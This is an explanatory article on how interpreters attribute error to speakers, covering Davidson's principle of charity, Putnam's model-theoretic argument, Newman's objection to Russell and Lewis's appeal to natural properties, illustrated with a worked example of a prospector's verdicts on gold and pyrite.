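# Naturalness and the Attribution of Error to Speakers

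## What does it take to interpret a speaker, and what is a natural property?

In the philosophy of language and mind, an interpretation assigns meanings to a speaker's words, or contents to a thinker's beliefs and desires. To attribute error to someone is to judge that, on the correct interpretation, something they hold true is false. That judgement depends on what the words mean, and the same sentence may be true on a different interpretation. Philosophers therefore ask what rules out interpretations that would make speakers right about nearly everything. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) gave an influential answer that appeals to natural properties, which are properties whose instances are objectively alike. The debate began with human speakers and listeners, but it also bears on AI models that learn from human writing, much of which is false.

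### Belief and meaning

Anyone who sincerely asserts a sentence does so partly because of what it means to them and partly because of what they believe. A man who says that the kettle is hot takes those words to mean that the kettle is hot, and he believes that it is. Donald Davidson (1917–2003), another American philosopher, built a theory of interpretation on this dependence on both meaning and belief. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he considered an interpreter who cannot assume that the speaker shares his language. This interpreter cannot work out the speaker's beliefs first and infer the meanings from them, because he can make fine distinctions between beliefs only if he already understands the speaker's words. He also cannot start with the meanings, because he needs to know a good deal about what the speaker believes before he can tell what the speaker is saying.

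Following W. V. Quine, Davidson started from the attitude of holding a sentence true, which an interpreter can recognise before knowing what the speaker means or believes. An interpreter may notice that a woman accepts a certain sentence when it rains and rejects it when the sky is clear, without yet knowing what the sentence means or which belief leads her to accept it. Davidson called holding true "the vector of two forces", meaning and belief. The interpreter has one observation and two unknowns, as in the equation x + y = 10, where x remains open until something else fixes y.

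Davidson's example comes from sailing. A ketch and a yawl both have two masts, with the smaller one (the jigger) towards the stern. The jigger stands ahead of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. Suppose a ketch sails by and your companion admires the "handsome yawl". He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl and so have a false belief about it. But if his eyesight is good and his view clear, Davidson thought it more plausible that he uses the word "yawl" a little differently from you and has made no mistake about where the jigger stands. On that reading, he correctly believes that a boat with this rig is passing, and he calls such boats "yawls".

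The interpretation here depends on information about the friend's eyesight and line of sight. If he were half a mile away in haze, a false belief would better explain the same remark. Davidson thought people make such adjustments all the time, reinterpreting words to keep a reasonable account of what the speaker believes. He also thought the choice is never compulsory. When others think differently, he wrote, "no general principle, or appeal to evidence, can force us" to locate the difference in their beliefs rather than in their concepts.

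An unusual use of a word may still involve a false belief about language. Jonathan Bennett, reviewing Davidson's work, describes a speaker who says "connive" where he means conspire. This speaker has a false belief about how his hearer understands "connive", but his beliefs about the plotters may all be true.

### Error, lies and slips of the tongue

Error is defined by what a speaker holds true, which may differ from what the speaker says. Davidson observed that a person who asserts something represents himself as believing it. A liar does this without the belief, so a false statement from a liar is no evidence of a mistake. A speaker can also be in error while saying something true. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks the last train has gone but, to keep a customer in the shop, tells him it is still to come. If the train is running late, the shopkeeper has told the truth while trying to lie, but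 he is still in error because he believes the train has gone.

Someone who knows that a meeting is on Thursday might say "Tuesday" by a slip of the tongue, and take it back as soon as a colleague looks puzzled. The sentence was false, but the speaker never held it true. This also differs from the case of the friend at the harbour, who on Davidson's preferred reading would call the next ketch a yawl as well.

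An interpreter therefore cannot infer a person's beliefs directly from their utterances. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, held that the sentences a person could be brought to utter should normally express their firm beliefs, unless they have some special reason for deception or secrecy.

The definition also refers to the correct interpretation, and Lewis's paper considers what could make an interpretation correct. He imagined a man called Karl and an investigator who knows every physical fact about him, including his history and how he would move in other circumstances, but nothing about his mind or his language. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine, so far as anything does, what Karl believes, desires and means. He was not looking for a practical method of finding this out. Part of the answer is fit, which is how well an interpretation matches what someone says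 and does, and in what circumstances. For example, a state that counts as an intention to raise one's hand should typically make the hand go up. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defence of Lewis's theory, Elliott stresses that the theory also presumes people to be rational, but only more so than not, which leaves room for error.

### Crude and sophisticated charity

Davidson's own guide for the interpreter was the principle of charity. Crude charity is the rule of interpreting speakers so that as much as possible of what they believe comes out true. The interpreter begins by pairing each of the speaker's sentences with a condition that the interpreter thinks obtains just when the speaker holds the sentence true. If the woman in the earlier example accepts her sentence in the rain and rejects it otherwise, the interpreter takes it to mean that it is raining. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's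 *Donald Davidson* divides the policy into two principles. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter looks for consistency among the speaker's beliefs, and under the principle of correspondence, for agreement between those beliefs and the world.

Lewis's word "crude" fits the slogan better than it fits Davidson's practice. Lewis illustrated the crude version with Davidson's earlier remark that an interpreter tries to find the speaker "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". By 1974 Davidson was telling the interpreter to follow the policy only as far as possible, and to temper it with considerations of simplicity, hunches about social conditioning and knowledge of what he called explicable error. If the woman accepts her rain sentence on a dry afternoon while a garden sprinkler is hitting the window, an interpreter who notices the sprinkler can keep the translation and explain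 her error as a natural mistake.

Davidson thought that an interpreter has no choice but to be charitable. The interpreter starts with only a record of which sentences the speaker holds true. To work out what they mean, he must assume something about the speaker's beliefs, because he cannot discover those beliefs without already understanding the words. The only assumption open to him is that he and the speaker agree about most things. Davidson wrote that "there are no mistakes to make" until the interpreter has matched the speaker's sentences with his own in some systematic way.

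The same reasoning led Davidson to hold that error needs a background of true belief. For the friend with the yawl to have a false belief about its rig, he must have many true beliefs, such as that the thing in front of him is a boat, that it has masts, and that boats differ in where their masts stand. The more of these beliefs we take away, the less clear it is that he has any belief about rigs at all. In *The Method of Truth in Metaphysics* (2001, first published in 1977), Davidson concluded that error can be local but never massive.

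An interpreter who shares a speaker's mistake will count it as a true belief, so the need for agreement does not by itself show that their shared beliefs are true. Lewis conceded without embarrassment that interpreters can only judge by their own opinions, asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

Sophisticated charity, also called humanity, is the rule of attributing to speakers the beliefs that would be reasonable for someone with their life and evidence, whether or not those beliefs are true. Richard Grandy proposed a principle of this kind in *Reference, Meaning and Belief* (1973). Lewis did too in *Radical Interpretation*, where he held that an interpreter should attribute to a speaker even the errors the interpreter would have made with the speaker's evidence and training.

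### Natural properties

Unlike both kinds of charity, which concern what speakers believe, naturalness concerns the things there are to have beliefs about. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) begins his account of it with a very broad notion of a property. A property is simply a class of things, and to have the property is to belong to the class. The property of being a donkey is the class of all donkeys, including merely possible ones. Any class counts, even a gerrymandered one, whose members may share no real likeness and may be grouped only to get a wanted result. A teaspoon and the planet Neptune have a property in common because some class contains just those two.

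Lewis remarked that properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". They are so plentiful that they cannot account for resemblance. Any two things, whether perfect duplicates or the teaspoon and the planet, share infinitely many of them and fail to share infinitely many others.

He therefore marked off a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property are alike in some real respect, and natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause. In his view, the perfectly natural ones are the fundamental properties that physicists try to discover, such as mass, charge, and the quark properties called colour and flavour. He pointed to the finding that neutrinos are not all alike. Physicists were surprised that some natural property divides neutrinos from one another, since different neutrinos trivially belong to different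 classes.

Lewis left open what naturalness consists in. One option was the philosopher David Armstrong's theory that things resemble each other by sharing a universal, an entity wholly present in each of them. Another was to accept as a basic fact that some classes are natural and others are not. On either option the distinction is objective, so people do not make a property natural by taking an interest in it.

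The standard example of an unnatural property is grue, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for a puzzle about induction. In one simple version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has.

| Thing | Ordinary colour | Grue? |
|---|---|---|
| Emerald in a museum case | green | yes |
| Emerald nobody has dug up | green | no |
| Sapphire in a museum case | blue | no |
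| Sapphire nobody has dug up | blue | yes |

The museum emerald and the buried sapphire are both grue, but that does not make them alike in colour. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions differ for the emeralds still in the ground, which must be blue if they are grue.

Goodman showed that whether grue has a more complicated definition than green depends on the vocabulary one starts with. A thing is "bleen" if it is blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. Someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" as grue if already observed and bleen otherwise, and green then looks contrived because its definition is the more complicated one.

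Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, proposed a scheme that removes the symmetry by starting from the perfectly natural properties. Less natural properties are connected to these by "chains of definability", and a longer chain means less naturalness. Being silver has a short chain, since it is roughly being made of atoms with 47 protons. Lewis ranked the class of silver things as more natural than the class of metal things, followed by green things and then grue things. Cats, pencils and puddles need long chains but still count as moderately natural. Even the class of grue things is more natural than the countless utterly miscellaneous classes, which would need far longer chains.

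The starting vocabulary matters because a free choice of basic terms can make anything look simple. Lewis had shown this the year before, while discussing laws of nature. For any theory S, however complicated, we can coin a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where S holds. S then reduces to one short axiom, ∀x Fx ("everything is F"). Lewis's remedy was to let basic predicates refer only to perfectly natural properties. A property is less natural the longer its shortest definition in such a language.

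This measure is rough. Lewis gave no rule for counting the links in a chain, and he described the simplicity of a formulation as a difficult, unsolved problem. He did not think a finite definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties was enough to make a property natural, since many highly unnatural properties have one. Among properties that are not perfectly natural, he also counted a property as more natural if it belongs only to things with well-marked boundaries.

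Eligibility is how good a candidate something is for being meant or thought about. For Lewis, it depends on naturalness and so comes in degrees. Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality* traces Lewis's work on these questions to an early response to Davidson, and finds its most detailed form in Lewis's reply to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that almost any consistent theory comes out true on some interpretation. Objects, like properties, vary in eligibility. Lewis compared a cat named Bruce with the cat-shaped parcel of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. The density of matter and the mix of chemical elements change abruptly at Bruce's edges, while nothing in particular changes at the edges of the parcel, so Bruce is a much better candidate for what a name refers to. People can still talk about things with low eligibility, as they do when they use the English word "grue"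 to mean grue.

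## Why can almost any speaker be interpreted as always right?

Suppose a prospector is looking at ten yellow lumps, numbered 1 to 10. Lumps 1 to 7 are gold, and lumps 8 to 10 are pyrite, a mineral that people often mistake for gold. He calls lumps 1 to 8 "gold" and denies that 9 and 10 are gold. If we take his word "gold" to mean gold, he is right about nine lumps and wrong about lump 8.

A second interpreter proposes that the prospector's word applies to lumps 1 to 8 and to nothing else on the table. The class of things a word applies to is its extension, and with this extension all ten verdicts are true. On this interpretation, the prospector has not mistaken pyrite for gold, because he was not talking about gold. Davidson reinterpreted his friend's word "yawl" in a similar way, but he had evidence that the friend's eyesight was good. The second interpreter has no such evidence, only the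 fact that his interpretation makes ten verdicts true instead of nine.

He could have done the same whatever the prospector had said. With a yes or a no for each of the ten lumps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of verdicts. Each pattern matches exactly one possible extension of "gold" among the lumps, the one containing just those that got a yes. If the prospector had called only the pyrite "gold", the extension {8, 9, 10} would have made him right about all ten lumps. So if an interpreter may use any extension at all, no pattern contains a mistake.

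Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well machines generalise from examples, calls this situation "shattering". A hypothesis, in the simplest case, is a rule that gives every item one of two labels. A class of hypotheses shatters a set of items if, for every possible way of labelling them, some hypothesis in the class gives exactly those labels (Sterkenburg 2024, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*). Here the lumps are the items, the verdicts are the labels and the extensions are the hypotheses. The unrestricted class of extensions shatters the ten lumps and would shatter any larger sample too.

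A restricted class of hypotheses can fail to fit the data. In *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) take points on a flat surface and allow only hypotheses that separate the two labels with a straight line. Such lines shatter any three points that are not themselves in a line, but not the four corners of a square, because no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Someone who claims that a line will separate the labels therefore risks being wrong once there are four points. Corfield and colleagues connect this with Karl Popper's idea of falsifiability: if the class is too rich, some hypothesis in it will be perfectly accurate whatever the data. Likewise, the second interpreter's claim that the prospector is right on some extension would have been true whatever the prospector had said, so it is no evidence of how well he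 knows gold.

A learner who has matched ten labels perfectly can still be wrong about the eleventh, and according to Sterkenburg, no method can guarantee good learning when the hypothesis class shatters samples of every size. An interpreter doesn't face this risk if fit is all there is to meaning, because when the prospector calls an eleventh lump "gold", the interpreter adds it to the word's extension.

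Evidence about what the prospector would say in other circumstances does not help either. Suppose he would call lump 8 "gold" by lamplight and "not gold" in daylight. No class of lumps makes both verdicts true, but the interpreter can take the word to apply to a lump in a certain light rather than to the lump alone. There are now twenty verdicts and 1,048,576 possible patterns, and each pattern again has its own extension that makes every verdict in it true.

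### From one word to a whole theory

So far the interpreter has reinterpreted only "gold", and the prospector can still make mistakes as long as the other words keep their usual meanings. Suppose he also believes that nothing gold dissolves in nitric acid. Lump 8 is pyrite, which does dissolve in it. If lump 8 is in the extension of "gold", his general belief is false, and if it is not, his verdict on lump 8 is false. To make both true, the interpreter must reinterpret another expression, perhaps by excluding lump 8 from the extension of "dissolves in nitric acid".

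Lewis reached the same point from a theory of how new words get their referents. A detective says that Jack the Ripper did certain things, and so introduces the name for whoever did them. If nobody did all of them, the name may go to the person who comes closest, and then some of what the detective says about Jack is false. A detective who suspects a couple can use one theory to introduce two names together, "Jack the Ripper" and "Jill the Slasher". Lewis thought this kind of account, called descriptivism, was a substantial part of the truth about reference. But it explains new words by means of old ones, and doesn't explain how the old ones got their referents.

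Global descriptivism applies the method to every word at once. On this view, the intended interpretation is whichever one makes the speaker's total theory true, or close enough to true. Lewis left "total theory" vague. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, takes it to be the sum of common platitudes, the sentences people find too obvious to question. For the prospector, we can take it to be everything he holds true.

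Allowing near misses meant the detective could be wrong, because "murder" and "Whitechapel" already had meanings and there might be nobody who fitted his description exactly. Global descriptivism also allows near misses, but they are almost never needed. No meanings are fixed in advance, so some interpretation nearly always makes the whole theory true.

A theory with three objects and one relation shows why. Suppose someone compares the weights of a feather, an anvil and a brick, and believes the three comparisons in the table below. He also believes that nothing is heavier than itself, and that if one thing is heavier than a second and the second is heavier than a third, the first is heavier than the third. In fact the anvil is the heaviest and the feather the lightest, so two of his comparisons are false in the ordinary sense.

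The speaker's theory is consistent, so it has a model: a collection of things, with a referent for each name and an extension for each predicate, on which every sentence of the theory is true. We can use the numbers 3, 2 and 1 as the collection. "The feather" refers to 3, "the anvil" to 2 and "the brick" to 1, and "heavier than" means greater than. We can then map 3 to the feather, 2 to the anvil and 1 to the brick, and reinterpret "heavier than" so that it holds between two objects whenever the first object's number is greater than the second's.

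| Sentence | In the model | Pair copied to the objects | True in the ordinary sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feather is heavier than the anvil | 3 > 2 | feather, anvil | no |
| The anvil is heavier than the brick | 2 > 1 | anvil, brick | yes |
| The feather is heavier than the brick | 3 > 1 | feather, brick | no |

On the copied interpretation, "heavier than" applies only to these three ordered pairs. All three comparisons and both general sentences are true because the objects are now related in the same pattern as the numbers. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, so "heavier than" has 2⁹ = 512 possible extensions. This one was chosen because it makes the speaker's theory true, without regard to the objects' weights.

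"The feather" didn't have to refer to the feather, either. If we map 3 to the brick, 2 to the feather and 1 to the anvil, and copy the relation in the same way, the theory is true again, but "the feather" now refers to the brick. There are six ways to map the three numbers onto the three objects, and each gives an interpretation on which the speaker makes no mistake.

Lewis's general result is that "(almost) any world can satisfy (almost) any theory". The first "almost" excludes worlds with too few things. A theory that requires four distinct objects cannot be true in a world of three. The second "almost" excludes inconsistent theories. If the prospector accepts both "Lump 8 is gold" and "Lump 8 is not gold", with no change in the light or anything else, no model makes both sentences true.

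Neither exception leaves much room for error. Most mistakes, including the one about lump 8, involve no contradiction and have nothing to do with how many things exist. Lewis said it would be incredible enough if a theory could be wrong only about the size of the world. The exception for inconsistency also depends on the logical words keeping their meanings. If "not" could be reinterpreted as freely as "gold", an interpreter could make a contradiction true by taking "not" to mean "indeed". Lewis, following Robert Farrell, complained that Putnam had no right to treat the meanings of logical words as already settled, though this assumption was a concession to Putnam's opponents and did not help his argument.

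The proof needs very little mathematics. A consistent theory has a model by definition. Any copy that preserves the model's pattern of relations satisfies the same sentences, and the world can supply a copy if it contains enough things. The theorems that Putnam's readers associate with the argument add only what Lewis called "a couple of footnotes". Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a theory has a model if nobody can derive a contradiction from it in first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some"). The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that such a theory has models of every infinite size if it has one infinite model, so any infinite world contains enough things to supply one.

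### Putnam's conclusion about ideal theories

Hilary Putnam's own target was metaphysical realism, the view that the world is independent of our representations of it and that even a theory that passes every test we could devise might be false. To argue against it, Putnam (1977) imagined an ideal theory in *Realism and Reason*. The theory is complete and consistent, predicts every observation correctly as far as anyone can tell, and is as simple, beautiful and plausible as we like. He left open only whether this theory is true.

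Putnam assumed that the world has infinitely many pieces and that the theory implies there are infinitely many things, so the theory has a model of the same size as the world. He mapped the model's individuals one to one onto the pieces of the world and used the mapping to carry the relations across, as with the feather and the anvil. The resulting interpretation makes the whole theory true of the world. It also agrees with observation, since a sentence such as "there is a cow in front of me" comes out true on it if the theory contains that sentence. A realist may object that this is not the intended interpretation, but Putnam asked what else could make an interpretation the intended one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* presents the argument's outcome as a demand that the realist explain what an intended model must satisfy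 beyond every test of observation and theory.

In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) gave a version that concedes more to the realist. He let observation words such as "red", "hard" and "touches" keep their correct extensions among the things and events that people can observe. He then took a model of the ideal theory and replaced each member that stood for an observable thing with the thing itself. Words for observable things then refer as the realist wants, but the reference of words for everything else is as unconstrained as before.

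This version still allows ordinary mistakes. A speaker who calls a visible grey stone red is wrong, and Putnam allowed that present-day science may lead to false predictions and so be false. The prospector can also be wrong again in some cases. If someone watches lump 8 dissolve in nitric acid, and "dissolves" keeps its ordinary extension among observable events, then the prospector cannot be right both about the lump and about gold in general. But an ideal theory of things nobody observes directly, such as electrons, cannot be mistaken. To extend the result to "cat" and "dog", Putnam required the theory to predict only sense data, the experiences that observers have, which leaves the reference of words for physical objects no more fixed than that of "electron".

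Lewis noticed that the proof doesn't require the theory to be ideal. It works for any consistent total theory to which global descriptivism applies, so if all the words are free, a crank with consistent beliefs is as right as the best science. Putnam drew the conclusion only for ideal theories, and Lewis suggested that Putnam may have had a forward-looking form of descriptivism in mind. On this form, the prospector's words refer to whatever would make true the theory that inquiry would eventually reach from his current beliefs. He can then be wrong today about lump 8, if the eventual theory denies that it is gold. The eventual theory still cannot be wrong, except about the size of the world.

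Interpreting speakers as always right removes some disagreements as well as errors. Putnam imagined extraterrestrials with advanced mathematics who reject the axiom of choice, which human mathematicians generally accept. (According to the axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets there is a way of choosing one member from each, even if nobody can state a rule for the choice.) The axiom is true on the interpretations that fit our theory and false on those that fit theirs. Putnam concluded that neither side is mistaken, because they are not talking about the same models. By the same reasoning, a partner who looks at lump 8 and denies that it is gold does not contradict the prospector, because each man is speaking truly about a different class of lumps.

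Putnam took this as a reason to give up metaphysical realism. Lewis accepted the derivation but rejected its premise, because he thought it plain that even an ideal theory might be false. He compared the position to a joke about a theorist who answers a counterexample by saying that his critic has misread him, since he intended his words to have no counterexamples. Lewis concluded that global descriptivism could be part of the truth about reference, but that something else must rule out at least some of the interpretations that make the speaker right. He proposed the eligibility of the referents. Putnam would dismiss this as "just more theory" for an interpretation to make true, and Williams thinks an interpretation in arithmetic may defeat it.

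### Newman's objection to Russell

Lewis credited the argument, apart from some mathematical detail, to the mathematician M. H. A. Newman. Newman's (1928) *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* responded to a book published the year before by Bertrand Russell, who held that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman explained structure with a map of acquaintances, which has a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two people who know each other. The dots and the people have the same structure, although being joined by a line is nothing like knowing someone.

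Newman argued that if we know only the structure of the unperceived world, we can say only that some relation gives it that structure. This is true of any collection with the right number of members, because we can always pair the members off in the required pattern. So Russell's claim to know the world's structure is only a claim about how many things there are. Putnam applied the same reasoning to reference half a century later.

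Newman considered a defence that resembles later attempts to restore the possibility of error. On this defence, a relation that is only a list of pairs is fictitious, and only real relations count. He took four objects named *a*, α, β and γ, and a relation that joins *a* to each of the others and joins no other pair. As a list, this relation is fictitious by the proposed standard. But it also holds between exactly those objects whose names come from different alphabets, so it is more than a list. Once the objects have names, we can find a contrived relation of this kind for any structure. The defender therefore has to say that such relations are trivial and that only important ones count. Newman thought this would make importance one of the "prime unanalysable qualities" of the world's constituents, which he called absurd. Lewis was prepared to treat a very similar distinction, between natural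 and unnatural classes, as basic.

Newman also set conditions for a successful classification of relations. It must apply to things that nobody perceives, and it must not be provable that the favoured class contains a relation for every possible structure. Even if this could not be proved, he wanted evidence that some structures lack a favoured relation. In the language of learning theory, the favoured relations must not shatter the world. If they did, we could still interpret every speaker as right while using only favoured relations.

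### Permutation arguments leave the errors in place

Philosophers often discuss Putnam's argument together with another that also assigns bizarre referents to ordinary words. In Williams's example of the second argument, "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "the Taj Mahal" refers to a man called Billy, while other names keep their usual referents. Every predicate undergoes the same swap, so if Billy runs and the Taj Mahal does not, "runs" now applies to the Taj Mahal and not to Billy. "Billy runs" is still true, because the name and the predicate have changed together.

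The proof works for any permutation φ, a rule that sends each object to an object so that every object is hit exactly once. Under the new interpretation, a name that referred to *a* refers to φ(*a*), and a predicate applies to φ(*x*) exactly when it used to apply to *x*. The name's new referent is therefore in the predicate's new extension exactly when its old referent was in the old extension. This means that every simple sentence keeps its truth value, as does every sentence built from simple ones with the logical words.

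False sentences keep their truth values too. In the following table, the permutation swaps lumps 1 and 8.

| Interpretation | "Lump 1" refers to | "Lump 8" refers to | Extension of "gold" | "Lump 1 is gold" | "Lump 8 is gold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | lump 1 | lump 8 | 1 to 7 | true | false |
| Permuted | lump 8 | lump 1 | 2 to 8 | true | false |
| Fitted to the verdicts | lump 1 | lump 8 | 1 to 8 | true | true |

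On the permuted interpretation, the prospector is talking about different lumps, but "Lump 8 is gold" is still false. To make him right, an interpreter has to change a predicate's extension without a matching change in what the names refer to, as in the last row.

Williams uses permutations to argue against theories on which facts about whole sentences settle what each word means. If such a theory requires only that the right sentences be true, it cannot explain why "Billy" refers to Billy rather than to the Taj Mahal. Williams finds this unacceptable, but notes that Davidson endorsed it. Someone who agrees with Davidson can still hold that speakers make mistakes, since permuting what the words refer to doesn't change which sentences are false.

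Both arguments apply to the case of the feather. Permuting the objects turns any of the six interpretations into any other, so they all make the same sentences true. We had already removed the speaker's errors by letting his own theory decide what "heavier than" applies to.

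## How does an eligibility constraint make false belief possible?

An interpreter who may use any class as an extension can make whatever the prospector says true, so the missing constraint cannot come from anything more the prospector says. Many philosophers would look for it in causes, holding that "gold" refers to gold because lumps of gold played the right part in causing people to use the word. Lewis doubted this. He thought causal links matter to reference because speakers have them in mind. For example, a woman may think of Vienna as the city she has heard about under that name, which gives her one more description for the city to fit. Lewis also thought that nobody could explain causation without natural properties, and that a causal constraint would therefore need them anyway.

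Lewis looked instead at the things words refer to. He wrote that "it takes two to make a reference" and thought philosophers had been searching on the wrong side. He took the idea from Gary Merrill's 1980 paper *The Model-Theoretic Argument Against Realism*, which proposed that only some things and classes are eligible as referents. Merrill was not a realist and did not endorse the proposal, but said that Putnam's opponents ought to make it. According to the University of Manchester's *letter of the month september 2018* (2018), Lewis was already reacting to it in a letter of October 1978, before he and Armstrong began discussing naturalness. Philosophers now call the resulting view reference magnetism. On this view, what a word means depends partly on how people use it and partly on how eligible the candidate meanings are.

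### Eligibility as all or nothing

In the simplest version of the constraint, which Lewis gave in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, every property is either natural or not. A class is eligible as the extension of a predicate only if its members are exactly the things under discussion that share some natural property. An eligible interpretation gives every predicate an eligible extension. An "intended" interpretation must be eligible and make the theory true.

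Suppose only five classes of the prospector's ten lumps are eligible. He calls lumps 1 to 8 "gold" and denies that 9 and 10 are gold, so each class gives him a different number of errors.

| Eligible class | Lumps in it | Lumps he gets wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1 to 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Any lump | 1 to 10 | 9, 10 | 2 |
| Silver-bearing | 1 to 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 |
| Pyrite | 8 to 10 | 1 to 7, 9, 10 | 9 |
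| Magnetic | 9, 10 | all ten | 10 |

There are still 1,024 possible patterns of verdicts, but only five match an eligible class exactly. Each of the other 1,019 contains at least one mistake on every eligible interpretation. The prospector's pattern is one of these, because the class of lumps 1 to 8 is not eligible.

On the strict version, then, the prospector's verdicts have no intended interpretation. Lewis expected this to happen sometimes, even to ideal theories. He thought this was as it should be, since finding a theory that fits the world is an achievement only if we could have failed. But the strict version implies only that the prospector is wrong somewhere. To find his mistake, we also need global descriptivism's allowance for near misses, which now makes a difference because only five classes are available. The closest eligible class is gold, which fits all his verdicts except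 the one about lump 8.

The result depends on how few classes are eligible. If 1,000 classes had been eligible, only 24 patterns would contain a mistake. It also depends on how much the speaker has said. Of lumps 5 and 8, the gold class contains only lump 5, the pyrite class only lump 8, the class of all lumps both, and the silver-bearing class neither. These four classes shatter the pair, so a speaker who judged only those two lumps would be right on some eligible interpretation whatever he said. Three lumps have eight patterns, so five classes cannot shatter any three lumps.

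Newman required that the favoured relations not include one for every possible structure. The five classes easily meet that condition, but only because we chose them. Lewis's own answer to Putnam depends on the assumption that natural properties are sparse in the actual world.

### Trading eligibility against fit

Lewis thought the all-or-nothing version drew its line in the wrong place. A line around the perfectly natural properties is sharp, but it excludes cats, pencils and gold, which we have words for. A line around everything finitely definable from those properties would let in so much that the original problem might return.

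People can refer even to very ineligible things. Lewis mentioned an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, and remarked that he had just referred to it. He therefore made eligibility a matter of degree. An interpretation is better the more eligible its referents are overall and the closer it comes to making the speaker's total theory true. These two criteria can conflict, and the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between them. Other things being equal, a word means blue rather than grue, and a pupil doing sums means addition rather than a contrived rule that matches addition for small numbers.

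The balance also explains why people had words for sticks, cats and stars long before they had words for the colour and flavour of quarks, which are far more natural. If "cat" referred to some property of quarks, nearly everything people say about cats would be false. Lewis concluded that the correct interpretations of older languages were the best on balance, although they did not assign words the most eligible referents.

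Lewis measures a property's naturalness by the length of its definition. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, turns this into a simple measure of eligibility. We count the connectives ("and", "or", "not") in each property's shortest definition and add up the counts for all the words in the interpretation. The lower the total, the more eligible the interpretation.

For the lumps, we can pretend that the five classes and the individual lumps have simple names of their own. Each reading of "gold" then gets a score:

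score = number of errors + w × number of connectives

The lowest score wins. The weight w is the number of errors we would accept to avoid one connective. The ordinary meaning of "gold" scores 1, for the error about lump 8. "Gold or lump 8" has no errors and one connective, so it scores w. It loses to the ordinary meaning if w is greater than 1 and wins if w is less than 1. If w is zero, we are back with the second interpreter, who considered only fit. The pretence makes "gold or lump 8" look simpler than it is, since a language of perfectly natural predicates has no names for individual lumps, and we would need a long description to single out this one.

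"Not magnetic" is a less contrived rival. It gets all ten verdicts right, since the magnetic reading got them all wrong, and defining it takes only one connective. (It was not a candidate on the all-or-nothing version, because Armstrong's theory has no universal of not being golden and, by the same reasoning, none of not being magnetic.) An interpreter can deal with this rival by collecting more verdicts. Suppose the prospector looks at another 110 lumps, none of them magnetic. He calls the fifty that are pure gold "gold", and denies that the other sixty, which are quartz, slate, coal or chalk, are gold. "Not magnetic" now has sixty errors, while gold still has one.

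He then comes to fifty more lumps of pyrite, also not magnetic, and calls every one "gold". The table gives the scores before and after this batch, with a weight of 5.

| What "gold" means | Connectives | Errors on 120 lumps | Score | Errors on 170 lumps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 51 | 51 |
| Pyrite | 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Any lump | 0 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Gold or lump 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 50 | 55 |
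| Gold or pyrite | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Not magnetic | 1 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 65 |
| Gold or pyrite, and not magnetic | 3 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The reading "gold" wins easily on the first 120 lumps, but "gold or pyrite" wins just as easily after the next fifty. An interpretation is penalized only once for its definition, however often the speaker uses the word, but it is penalized for every error. Even a clumsy definition can therefore win if it removes enough errors. With a weight of 5, the two readings are tied after six of the new pyrite lumps, and "gold or pyrite" leads from the seventh.

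The errors have to be regular as well as frequent to change what the prospector means. If he had wrongly called fifty lumps "gold" that had nothing in common, only a list of the individual lumps would make him right. Including lump 8, that list needs 51 connectives and scores 255, against 51 for gold. He would still mean gold and would be wrong 51 times.

Interpreting "gold" as "gold or pyrite" doesn't make the prospector infallible either. He is now right about lump 8 but wrong about lumps 9 and 10, which he refused to call "gold" although they are pyrite. His belief that nothing gold dissolves in nitric acid also becomes false, since pyrite does. The score counts only verdicts on single lumps, and including general beliefs would require a further rule for how many verdicts each is worth.

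Nobody has a principled way to set the weight. Lewis accepted that "the terms of trade are vague" and expected moderate indeterminacy of reference as a result. In this example, though, any weight above 1 favours gold on the first 120 lumps, and any weight between 1 and 49 favours "gold or pyrite" on all 170. The choice of weight matters for the cases in between. With a weight of 5, the meaning changes at the seventh lump of new pyrite, and with a weight of 30, at the thirty-second.

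If two readings fit equally well, giving eligibility any weight at all favours the more eligible one. Williams discusses a real case from Hartry Field, Isaac Newton's word "mass". Modern physics distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass, which also includes a contribution from an object's energy of motion. Newton believed that an object's mass does not change with its speed, which is true only of rest mass. He also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which at high speeds is true only of relativistic mass. Each reading therefore makes one of his beliefs false. Lewis cited the case as an example of a word referring equally to both candidates. Williams argues that if we want to say that Newton was theorising about what we now call mass, something must break the tie in favour of rest mass. Rest mass is the same in every frame of reference, and physicists find it more interesting.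 If it is also more natural, then Newton's word refers to it, and he was right that mass does not change with speed but wrong about momentum.

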